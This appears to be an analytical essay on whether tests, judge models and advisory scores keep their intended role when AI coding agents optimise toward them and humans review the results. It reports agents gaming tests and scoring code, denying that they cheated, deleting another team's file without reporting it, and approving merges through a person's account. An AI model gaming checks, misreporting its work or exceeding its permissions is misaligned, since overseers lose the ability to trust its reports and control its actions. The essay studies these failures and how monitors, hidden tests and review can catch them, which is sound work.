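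Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from aviation, medical AI and chatbots. Their most direct evidence about agents is a study by Dhanorkar and others of experienced developers who supervised coding agents. These developers tended to assume that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its unit tests. They also felt distant from code they had to review, and found even simple problems hard to locate and fix. The paper also cites developers' own accounts of boredom and fatigue. These findings show how people supervise agents now, but they don't establish that supervising agents made anyone less skilled. To find that out, researchers would have to test the same engineers before and after a long period of supervising agents, and compare them with engineers who had kept writing code.

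## Does a metric stay accurate once an agent is working toward it?

Experiments that compare people with an AI's advice usually hold the AI's accuracy fixed. The billing company can't assume its tests will stay equally accurate, because its agent reads the test results after every run and keeps changing the code until the results improve.

The metric may omit part of the goal from the start, as when no test covers how the new service rounds yen invoices. The agent may exploit the metric, for instance by marking failing tests as "skipped". Or a judge model may read an account of unfinished work and return "done". These failures need different fixes. Adding a rounding test won't help if the agent can skip it too, and locking the test files won't reveal a rule that nobody wrote down.

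A gap in test coverage exists before the agent starts, but it does more damage when the work ends as soon as the tests pass. A programmer who knows the Japanese customers might fix the rounding even if no test checks it, but an agent that stops when the tests pass may never look at it.

### What passing tests leave out

*Research Update* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, compares automated tests with human review of the same work. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. The agent never saw the programmers' tests, and its code passed all of them in 38% of attempts. The researchers read 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to merge.

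| Problem | Share of the 11 submissions that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts lack tests of their own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Errors of formatting or typing | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

A pass was good evidence that the main function worked but almost no evidence about the other rows. The researchers estimated that passing submissions would still need an average of 26 minutes of repairs. Four submissions are too few for any single percentage to mean much. The reviewers were also METR staff, who might have been stricter or more lenient than the people who run the projects.

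METR's next study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), dealt with both problems. Four maintainers, the people who decide what enters an open-source project, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems that grades solutions with tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

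The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the tests' pass rate was still 24 percentage points higher on average than the maintainers' acceptance rate. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

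How bad this is for the billing company depends on what it wants. Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which makes them false completions by any definition. Others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The company might accept such code if it will retire the new service in a year, but it shouldn't if it has to maintain the service for ten years.

The models also had only one attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. Maintainers approved only 68% of the code that their own projects had already accepted, so some of the disagreement between tests and reviewers must come from the reviewers.

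If developers improve their models partly by training them to pass tests, the gap between pass rate and acceptance rate should widen over time. METR found some sign of this, as the models' pass rate rose 9.6 points a year faster than their acceptance rate. But that estimate is only weakly significant, and it falls to 4.1 points, with a very large margin of error, when the comparison is limited to models that were the best of their time. The evidence that there was a gap is therefore stronger than the evidence that it was growing.

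Those models are now old, and a more recent benchmark comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask whether a maintainer would merge a change, and they grade it on criteria that maintainers wrote for each task. Some of the criteria are blockers, and in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a solution that fails the blockers scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% in October and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These scores are weighted averages over the criteria, not the share of work that maintainers would merge, but they show that current agents fall well short of what maintainers ask for.

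The six models that Cognition compares scored within 8 points of one another on version 1.1, the previous version of the benchmark. On version 2.0, which has larger tasks and stricter criteria, their scores spanned 22 points, and SWE-2 dropped from third place to last. Companies that chose an agent by the older score could have thought the models were nearly equal.

Tests can also reject good work. According to a 2026 page on SWE-bench Verified by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI declared in February that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. METR had found a wrong rejection on only 1 of the 27 problems it checked for this, a small sample from three projects.

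As agents get better, even a few faulty tests cause a larger share of the failures. Suppose that 4 tasks in 100 have a test that rejects correct work. An agent that does half of the tasks correctly will fail about 52, only 2 of them because of a faulty test. An agent that does 96 correctly will fail about 8, about half of them because of a faulty test. In the migration, where a failed test starts another round, a very good agent could spend much of the night changing correct code to satisfy a faulty test.

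### When the agent exploits the metric

*Reward hacking* is raising a score without doing the work that the score is supposed to measure. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of an agent that does machine-learning work and can improve its reported result by altering the code that calculates it.

Some models do such things far more often than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security startup Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating can mean interfering with the program that scores the agent, meeting a goal by means that defeat its purpose, or doing something that was off limits. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file that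 another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

The next table shows how such rates could affect a rule that closes a goal when the tests pass. The assumptions are that cheating always produces a pass, that honest work passes 80% of the time, and that honest work that passes always meets the goal.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Passes that would be honest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 99% |
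| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 90% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 32% |

In the earlier example with the quick reviewer, closing a goal automatically was cheaper than reviewing it if the signal was right more than 98% of the time for goals where a false completion cost $2,000, or more than 82% for goals where it cost $200. On these assumptions, the company could automatically close the $2,000 goals for GPT-6.2 Astra but not for Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Neon, and it shouldn't automatically close even the $200 goals for the last two models. Although all five models would face the same 142 tests, a single rule for all of them would make the company either pay for reviews that GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't need or accept many false completions from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

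I would not put much weight on the exact percentages.

Gray Swan's scenarios aren't billing migrations, and some of the cheating, such as the deleted file, wouldn't change a test result. The measurements are also rough. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, and in the example above only the lower figure would justify closing the expensive goals automatically.

Switching to a different version of a model can matter as much as switching developers. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times the rate of Opus 5.5. If the billing company lets staff choose the model from a menu or accepts new versions automatically, it could easily overlook the need to remeasure its rule.

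*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how far cheating can inflate a pass rate by running 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and auditing every run. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes were false. Telling the models not to cheat, with a list of forbidden behaviour and a warning that cheating meant failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still produced false passes under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more under some of the instructions than without them. When the instructions ruled out looking up answers online, some of the cheating shifted to the system that ran the test.

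How often agents cheat also depends on what they have seen other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and a total of 20,111 agents. Some agents shared a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated. Rejection only partly prevented cheating, since 34% still cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected.

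The habit carried over to new work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Suppose the billing company divides its migration among ten agents with a shared log. If one of them skips three tests and the tracker accepts the result, the other nine may well do the same, and a flaw that would have spoiled a tenth of the work could spoil most of it. The company would need to remove the cheat from the log as well as reject it.

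Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor safeguard. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited scoring code even though they disavowed such strategies when asked. Britain's AI Security Institute later tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026).

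### How often judge models are wrong

A judge model can read far more of an agent's log than an engineer has time for, and it is good at finding obvious cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) set programming problems in an environment where agents could easily cheat by writing the expected answers into the code or editing the test files. It compared a judge model, tests that the agent couldn't see, and a check for edits to the test files, both with each other and with human review. The judge model was highly effective in clear-cut cases, and the hidden tests added very little.

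Judges can also raise too many false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on a study in which AI auditors caught about 98% of the reward hacking in agents' logs, though they missed some subtle cases. About three in five of the auditors' alarms were false.

That proportion depends on how often the agent cheats. Suppose a judge catches 98% of cheating and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. In 1,000 runs by an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time, it would catch about 8 cheats and flag about 50 honest runs, so only one flag in seven would be right. In 1,000 runs by an agent that cheats 62.8% of the time, about 97% of its flags would be right, though it would miss about 13 cheats. An engineer would soon learn to ignore the flags on the first agent but would rarely have reason to doubt those on the second.

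Studies of cheating leave out the judge's most ordinary mistake, which is to accept honest work that is incomplete. This is harder to detect because an agent that misunderstands the rounding rule leaves nothing unusual in the log, while one that edits a test file leaves a trace. A judge that catches 98% of cheating will therefore probably catch a smaller share of all false completions. Even for cheating, the organisations that rely on automated monitors are cautious about them. UK AISI revised its monitor several times and still treats the results as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its tool found in old evaluation logs, and warns that the tool may have missed others.

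Giving the judge access to the files would address one source of error. MPT Solutions' *Goodhart's Law Just Got a Slash Command* correctly argues that an evaluator that reads only the conversation, such as Claude Code's, verifies the agent's account of the work rather than the work itself. A judge that could open the test files might notice the three skipped tests that the agent failed to mention. But file access wouldn't help a judge that misreads the goal in the same way as the agent. Using a different model as the judge may help with that, to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

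### How one security company used goals

Trail of Bits came across several of these problems in a project it runs with OpenAI, which uses Codex goals to look for security bugs in widely used open-source software. One target was zlib, a data compression library. Codex kept going back to the parts of the code it had found first, so the engineers required it to cover more of the code. Codex then worked on coverage, and its search for bugs became noticeably weaker.

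The engineers solved this by taking coverage out of the goal. They had Codex survey the whole codebase and pick the five most promising places to attack, then started a separate session to find bugs in each. Another session was free to explore the rest of the codebase. Trail of Bits found that this worked far better, although it gives no figures. The result fits the incentive theory described earlier, which favours separating such tasks.

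Coverage was hard to check as well. Codex tended not to read all of the code even when instructed to, so the engineers built a tool that records which lines it has opened. This record is a better signal than the agent's own claim to have read everything, because it doesn't rely on the agent's account, but it doesn't show whether the agent understood what it read.

Codex sometimes reported "no bugs found". In code that experts have searched for years, this could be correct, or the agent could have given up early, and the report looks the same in both cases. Trail of Bits treats it as an intermediate result and states in the goal that the search must continue. This prevents the agent from finishing just by reporting no bugs, but an agent that can't finish without a bug may report a weak one.

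The engineers' system for the Rust compiler has checks against that. One judge model assesses whether a reported bug is a genuine security risk. A second judge, a different model, focuses on whether a working demonstration supports the report. A report reaches a person only if both judges agree. That person filters the results before the company sends anything to Rust's maintainers, because a bad report would waste the maintainers' time. Every Rust bug that the company submitted in the project came through this system. Trail of Bits doesn't say how many reports each judge removed, so it is hard to tell how much the second model contributed.

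### Whether better metrics solve the problem

Supporters of decisive metrics can reply that all of this is a reason to improve the metrics. The evidence supports that reply more strongly for exploitation than for coverage.

Hiding the tests prevents an agent from writing code that handles only their exact inputs. In its 2025 study, where the agent couldn't see the tests, METR found no such code among the submissions that passed. It did have to exclude runs in which the agent had found the original programmer's solution online. Hiding the tests also didn't fix the missing documentation, since no test checked for it.

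A hidden check is hard to keep hidden in a goal loop. If the software returns each failure to the agent as its next prompt, as Hermes does, the agent learns a little about the check from each one. The billing company could let the agent compare the two services on January's and February's invoices as often as it likes, then run the comparison on March's invoices once at the end and send the result to an engineer. If that comparison fails and the company passes the details to the agent, it needs another month's invoices for the next hidden check.

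Repairing a metric's weak points can work very well. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built a system in which coding agents search a benchmark for ways to get a high score without doing the task. It found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks. On four of the benchmarks, repairs cut the share of tasks an agent could exploit from nearly 100% to under 10%. A company could use the same method on its own tests before using them to close a goal, and repeat it when a more capable agent arrives. The repairs make a score harder to fake, but they don't add to what it measures.

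Testing a check on both correct and faulty code also rules out some easy ways to pass. When Trail of Bits had Codex turn past vulnerabilities into search rules, each rule had to match the vulnerable version of the code but not the repaired one, so a rule that matched everything or nothing would fail. The billing company could likewise run its invoice comparison on a copy of the new service with a deliberate rounding error. If that copy passed, the company would know the comparison wasn't checking the totals properly.

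Combining different checks has improved coverage the most. FrontierCode uses tests together with other checks of the maintainers' criteria, and Lu and colleagues report a false-positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier benchmark. If the earlier benchmark wrongly passed 20 bad solutions in 100, FrontierCode would pass about 4. The metric is better because maintainers wrote out what they would object to in each task. Doing this for a single migration might take an engineer as long as reviewing the code, but it could be an excellent use of the engineer's time at a company with 200 similar migrations a year.

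Even careful criteria miss what the people who wrote them didn't think of. MPT Solutions describes a developer who had an agent build a simple space game. The first version passed every automated check but contained little more than a triangle, a dot and three stars. The developer then added checks on the game's appearance. The game passed those too, but the program that took the test screenshots didn't draw text, so the checks hadn't covered the on-screen display. The display happened to work in a browser. MPT Solutions concludes that people should rely on a goal loop only where the measure and the goal are the same thing, and audit the result everywhere else. That conclusion fits the billing service's yen invoices, but it seems too strict for work where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, since a metric that is right 90% of the time may be good enough there.

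Training can undo some of these gains, because a model trained against a monitor's verdict may learn to satisfy the monitor without behaving better. The billing company cannot control how the developer trained its agent, but it can choose the month of invoices for the final comparison after the agent has finished, so that neither the developer nor the agent could have prepared for it.

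## Do advisory scores stay advisory?

Suppose the billing company has an engineer decide on every merge, and its tests and judge model trigger nothing automatically. After a hundred migrations, the records show that the engineer agreed with the judge model's verdict 98 times. The engineer may have examined each migration and found the verdict nearly always right. Or the engineer may have stopped looking after the first week, and the judge model's verdicts have in effect decided the merges since then. The difference can also matter in law, as the EU's SCHUFA ruling on credit scores made clear.

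### Measuring actual authority

An override rate means little unless the company also knows how often the verdict was wrong. Suppose 10 of the 100 verdicts were wrong and the engineer overrode 2. Even if both overrides were corrections, 8 errors got through. If both were mistakes, all 10 errors got through and the engineer added 2 more. For yes-or-no decisions, let *W* be the number of wrong verdicts, *O* the number of overrides and *c* the number of overrides that corrected a wrong verdict. Then:

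final errors = *W* + *O* − 2*c*

| Wrong verdicts | Overrides | Fewest final errors | Most final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

A perfect reviewer could override only two verdicts in a hundred if verdicts are rarely wrong, but not if one in ten is wrong. To estimate *W*, the company could re-examine a random sample of migrations after a few months, when most billing errors have had time to surface.

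Other tests look directly for the score's influence. One uses the cutoff at which many scores turn into a label. Suppose the judge model rates each migration from 0 to 100, and the screen shows "ready" from 80 upwards. Migrations that score 79 and 80 should be about equally good, so engineers who judge the work itself would approve both at about the same rate. If they approve 50% of those just below the cutoff and 90% of those just above it, the label probably determined the outcome in about 40% of these cases. Economists call this a regression discontinuity. It needs only past records, but it applies only near the cutoff, and it fails if anyone can push a score over the cutoff, as an agent would by revising its work until it reaches 80.

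The company could also plant wrong verdicts. It would show several engineers each of a set of old migrations whose outcomes it knows, with a verdict of "done" for a randomly chosen half of the engineers and "not done" for the other half. If 85% of those shown "done" approve the migration and 35% of those shown "not done" do, the verdict changed the decision about half the time. Planting faulty code instead would measure whether engineers catch errors, but not why they miss them.

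The easiest check is to measure the time spent on each case. An engineer who approves 3,000 changed lines in 40 seconds has not read them. A long interval is much weaker evidence that the engineer did read them, because the request may have sat unread in a queue.

For the official systems below, most of the public evidence is an override rate, so it leaves a good deal open.

### Scores that officials rarely changed

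Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer more of it. As The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) describes, an officer asks the woman a series of questions and enters her answers, and the program returns a level from no risk to extreme risk. Each level has a set of protective measures. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers occasionally and discreetly check on women with the lowest scores, while women with the highest get an alarm button.

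VioGén's risk score is officially a recommendation, and Spanish police train officers to overrule it when the evidence warrants, but officers accept it about 95% of the time. AlgorithmWatch traces that figure to a 2014 study. Ten years later, Spanish officials gave the same figure to the New York Times, whose investigation appeared in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* concludes that the decision is in effect "left to an algorithm" because protection depends on the score.

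That conclusion may be right, but the 95% doesn't establish it, since officers could agree that often with a good score after careful thought. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues also note that officers could raise the risk level but not lower it. An officer who thought a score too high had to leave it in place, and the records would count this as agreement. The score was therefore advisory when an officer thought it too low and decisive when an officer thought it too high, which is a defensible design if too little protection is the worse error.

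The outcomes are hard to interpret too. About 8% of women rated at "negligible" risk and 14% of those at "low" risk reported further harm, according to Spain's Interior Ministry. Those scores weren't all wrong, because low risk doesn't mean no risk. Since 2007, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had scored negligible or low.

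How bad this is depends on how many women received low scores. If 80% did, they would account for 56% of the killings reviewed, and their risk of being killed would be about a third of the other women's. Such a score would be informative, but an officer who followed it would give the least protection to the group in which most of the killings happen. Whether officers had doubts in those 55 cases is unknown. In January 2025 the Spanish government replaced the police protocol with the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), so the 95% figure describes the earlier arrangement.

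Poland's job centres had a stricter system from 2014 to 2019. A clerk asked each unemployed person questions from a computer. According to GISWatch, the software gave each piece of data a score from 0 to 8, and the total placed the person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, reports that 2% of the unemployed were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

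Clerks could correct the computer's choice, but reportedly did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. If even 5 profiles in 100 were wrong, clerks left at least 4 of those 5 uncorrected. According to accounts of the system, clerks had little time, worried about how their supervisors would react and thought the computer was more objective than they were.

An error was also hard to correct later. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska find in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many people out of employment programmes and gave them no right of appeal. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group that collected statistics from 100 labour offices, recommended creating such a right. Without it, only the clerk could stop a wrong profile from taking effect.

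The override rate may still understate how often clerks overruled the computer. The question about a person's main obstacle to finding work had 22 permitted answers. A clerk who expected the computer to assign the wrong profile could choose a different answer and get the profile they wanted without any record of an override. An engineer could similarly reword the goal until the judge model returned "done".

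### The dispute over predicted lengths of care

A lawsuit in Minnesota concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care, for example in a rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Its developer, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which used the program in its Medicare Advantage plans. These are private insurance plans that provide government-funded benefits to older Americans.

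Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, explain that the plaintiffs rely on plan materials stating that clinicians would make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth has described the program as merely "a guide".

The plaintiffs, who are former patients or their heirs, allege that practice was different. Their case draws on an investigation by the health news outlet STAT. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*, STAT reported that internal documents show managers set a goal for clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the number of days the program predicted. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that the complaint also alleges the company disciplined and fired employees who didn't follow the program's predictions.

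If the reported goal is accurate, it left almost no room for clinical judgment. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the goal applied to an average over many patients, an employee could allow one patient three extra days only by taking three days from others. Such a target would be better evidence of the prediction's actual authority than any override rate, because it would mean managers had told staff to agree with the prediction.

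No court has found that this happened. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith, according to *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* (Becker's Payer Issues). At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over at least some of the documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs had requested, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's Hospital Review).

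The case was still at the evidence stage in the autumn. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) had moved the deadlines for evidence and for class certification, which decides whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of other patients. At a hearing on 1 September, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026), the magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth to amend its response to the complaint and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. UnitedHealth filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) on 4 September.

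### Why agreeing is easier

People may follow a score because of automation bias, but they can also have good personal reasons to follow a score they doubt. Organisations often ask employees for written reasons only when they depart from a score, and a heavy caseload makes it harder to find time to write them. If there is a target for agreement, like the one STAT reported, each departure counts against the employee. Someone who followed the score can also point to it if the decision goes wrong, instead of having to defend their own judgment.

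A small calculation shows how strong these pressures can be. Let *p* be the probability, in the reviewer's opinion, that the score is wrong. Writing the reasons costs the reviewer *e*, a mistaken override brings blame *B*ₒ, and a mistaken agreement brings blame *B*ₐ. A reviewer who considers only these personal costs will override when:

*p* > (*e* + *B*ₒ) / (*B*ₐ + *B*ₒ)

| Situation | *e* | *B*ₒ | *B*ₐ | How sure the reviewer must be that the score is wrong |
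|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choices treated alike | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Written reasons for overrides only | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Most blame for mistaken overrides | 0 | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Written reasons, and most blame for mistaken overrides | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 92% |
| Written reasons, but most blame for mistaken agreement | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 25% |

The company's interests can be very different from the engineer's. If a false completion costs the company $2,000 and an unnecessary round costs it $50, it would want the engineer to send the migration back whenever the chance that "done" is wrong exceeds about 2.4%. An engineer in the fourth row, acting sensibly on their own interests, would wait until that chance exceeded 92% and so would merge nearly every doubtful migration.

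If people had to give a sentence of reasons for every decision, agreeing with the score would take as much effort as overriding it. Blame is harder to even out, because a company that investigates only its overrides never discovers when people were wrong to agree.

### Judges who kept their own view

Before 2011, judges in Kentucky could choose whether to look at a score that estimated a defendant's risk of misconduct before trial. A law that took effect in June 2011 required them to consider the score when they first set bail, according to the slides for *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*. The law also made release without payment the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Many judges still demanded money, although they had to state a reason for departing from the default.

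The law had a large effect at first. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, as The Intercept (2020) reports. More than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016 because, Stevenson said, judges "were going back to their prior ways."

The last row of the table may help explain this. A judge who releases somebody who then commits a serious crime will probably be criticized whatever the score was, and judges in Kentucky have to win elections. If the judge requires money bail and the defendant stays in jail, nobody can see whether release would have been safe. The judge also has no manager to set a target. This explanation is plausible, but the release figures alone can't confirm it, because the mix of defendants may also have changed. Stevenson and Doleac (2018),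 who compare Kentucky with Virginia, conclude more cautiously that the effects of such tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

The drift in Kentucky also doesn't mean that the judges' own decisions were better. In a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, an algorithm outperformed New York's judges, which is a reason to suspect that the Kentucky judges' decisions weren't better. The billing company's score could likewise lose its influence or gain too much while the written rule stays the same.

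In January 2005, the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*. Until then, judges had to stay within the guideline range except in limited circumstances. The range comes from a table and depends on the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's criminal record. For example, the range for a first offender at offence level 20 is 33 to 41 months.

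Sentences moved away from the guidelines, but not very far. According to the US Sentencing Commission, about 72% of sentences fell within the guideline range shortly before the Supreme Court began to unsettle the system in 2004, about 62% in the year after *Booker*, and about 54% by 2011. Many of the rest were reductions prosecutors had requested, often because the defendant had helped with an investigation. If those count as following the guidelines, about 86% of sentences followed them in the year after *Booker*. The Court noted in *Peugh v. United States* (2013) that judges had left the range without such a request in less than a fifth of cases since 2007.

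This is partly because a judge still has to calculate the guideline range first and justify any departure from it, and an appeal court may presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable. A company that relabels a decisive metric as advisory, but still shows it first and asks only those who disagree with it to give reasons, will probably see a similarly modest change.

### When regulators made the advice binding

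Regulators deliberately changed aircraft collision warnings from advice to commands. The warning system tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane were approaching each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the airliner's crew to descend, and moments later their warning system told them to climb. They followed the controller. The cargo plane's crew descended as their own system instructed. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board both planes.

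German investigators found that the rules on such warnings were incomplete and partly contradictory. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures so that pilots must follow the warning even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The warning is still called a "resolution advisory", and the pilot still flies the manoeuvre, but the system now determines its direction.

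The argument for a binding rule was unusually strong here because each crew's instruction is safe only if the other crew follows theirs, and obeying it can be fatal if they don't. An engineer who overrides a verdict on a merge doesn't create that kind of danger. But any company can learn from how regulators made the change. They named the signal, gave it priority over a particular person's instruction and wrote down the exception. If the billing company wants the verdict to settle merges, it can write such a rule and test it, whereas it can't test authority that the verdict has gained without anyone noticing.

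### Permission prompts and coding agents

Coding agents ask for approval much more often than officials score a case. An agent that asks to run a command is in effect recommending it, so the signal here is the request itself. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

Approving could be the right answer nearly every time, since most commands, such as listing the files in a folder, are harmless. Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous. Users who approve 97% of requests reject 30 in every thousand. The dangerous one could be among those 30, but we can't tell from the approval rate alone.

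The planted-command experiment described earlier is stronger evidence, because the testers approved most of the dangerous commands and did worse as a session went on. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer with a live billing service. But it is hard to explain the decline by anything they had learned about how dangerous each command was.

Developers describe some of this themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% thought they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved by default. However, 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as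 a stable preference, because it may come from fatigue.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%, not significantly different from the 67% among the others. Developers who inspected the exact changes to files approved some risky actions less readily, including destructive commands, perhaps because they had something concrete to look at.

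Many users go further and turn the prompts off. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt.

### Drift or earned trust

Anthropic attributes the growth of automatic approval mainly to users gradually coming to trust the agent. Its best evidence is that experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's interpretation is that they have stopped approving every step and instead watch for trouble. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, as would be expected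 if the agent had earned their trust.

These figures have other explanations. People who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the product enough to keep using it. Users who no longer approve each command also have more occasions to interrupt. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction, followed by slow or excessive work. So a higher rate of interruption doesn't establish that experienced users catch more dangerous actions.

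Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people relaxed because they had good evidence of safety. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which was necessary because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more. The survey covered a single point in time, so it can't show whether anyone's behaviour changed.

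Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. Between the first tenth and the last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on the code fell by 22%. In the same projects, the approval rate for pull requests written by human programmers fell. The agents' pull requests hadn't become smaller, so easier reviews are unlikely to explain the change.

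Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, mostly because comments fell as approval rose. That is weaker evidence than it seems, since reviewers who find fewer faults will also approve more and comment less. The agents received updates during those months, and nobody measured whether their code improved. Elapsed time is also a poor test of how closely reviewers read. The median wait before a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because of longer queues rather than closer reading.

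The evidence on code review is therefore mixed, because most reviews still didn't end in approval and better code could account for much of the change. The evidence on individual permission prompts points to drift. Most developers who click "approve" are probably right to expect a harmless command, but even when it's reasonable not to look, nobody is checking. If an engineer would approve a dangerous command as readily as a safe one, the agent has actual authority over both.

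Drift can go far enough that the record no longer shows whether a person decided at all. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a case at Bashi AI, a London start-up where Manji is the technical lead. To prepare for a security audit, the company required every change to its main codebase to have an approval from someone other than its author. From 3 October to 16 October 2026, all 263 merges that the rule covered had one, so an auditor who counted approvals would have found nothing missing. But in 71 of them (27%), a coding agent had submitted the only approval through Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions himself and left others to the agent, and he kept no record of which. This is one small company's account of itself, but any company that gives an agent a person's login could have the same gap.

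In response to its own figures, Anthropic has openly moved the authority to approve commands from the user to a separate model. In August 2026 it began to make "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In this mode, the model checks commands and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It blocked 89% of the planted commands, most of which testers had approved. An earlier version let through 17% of 52 risky actions from real sessions, so Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

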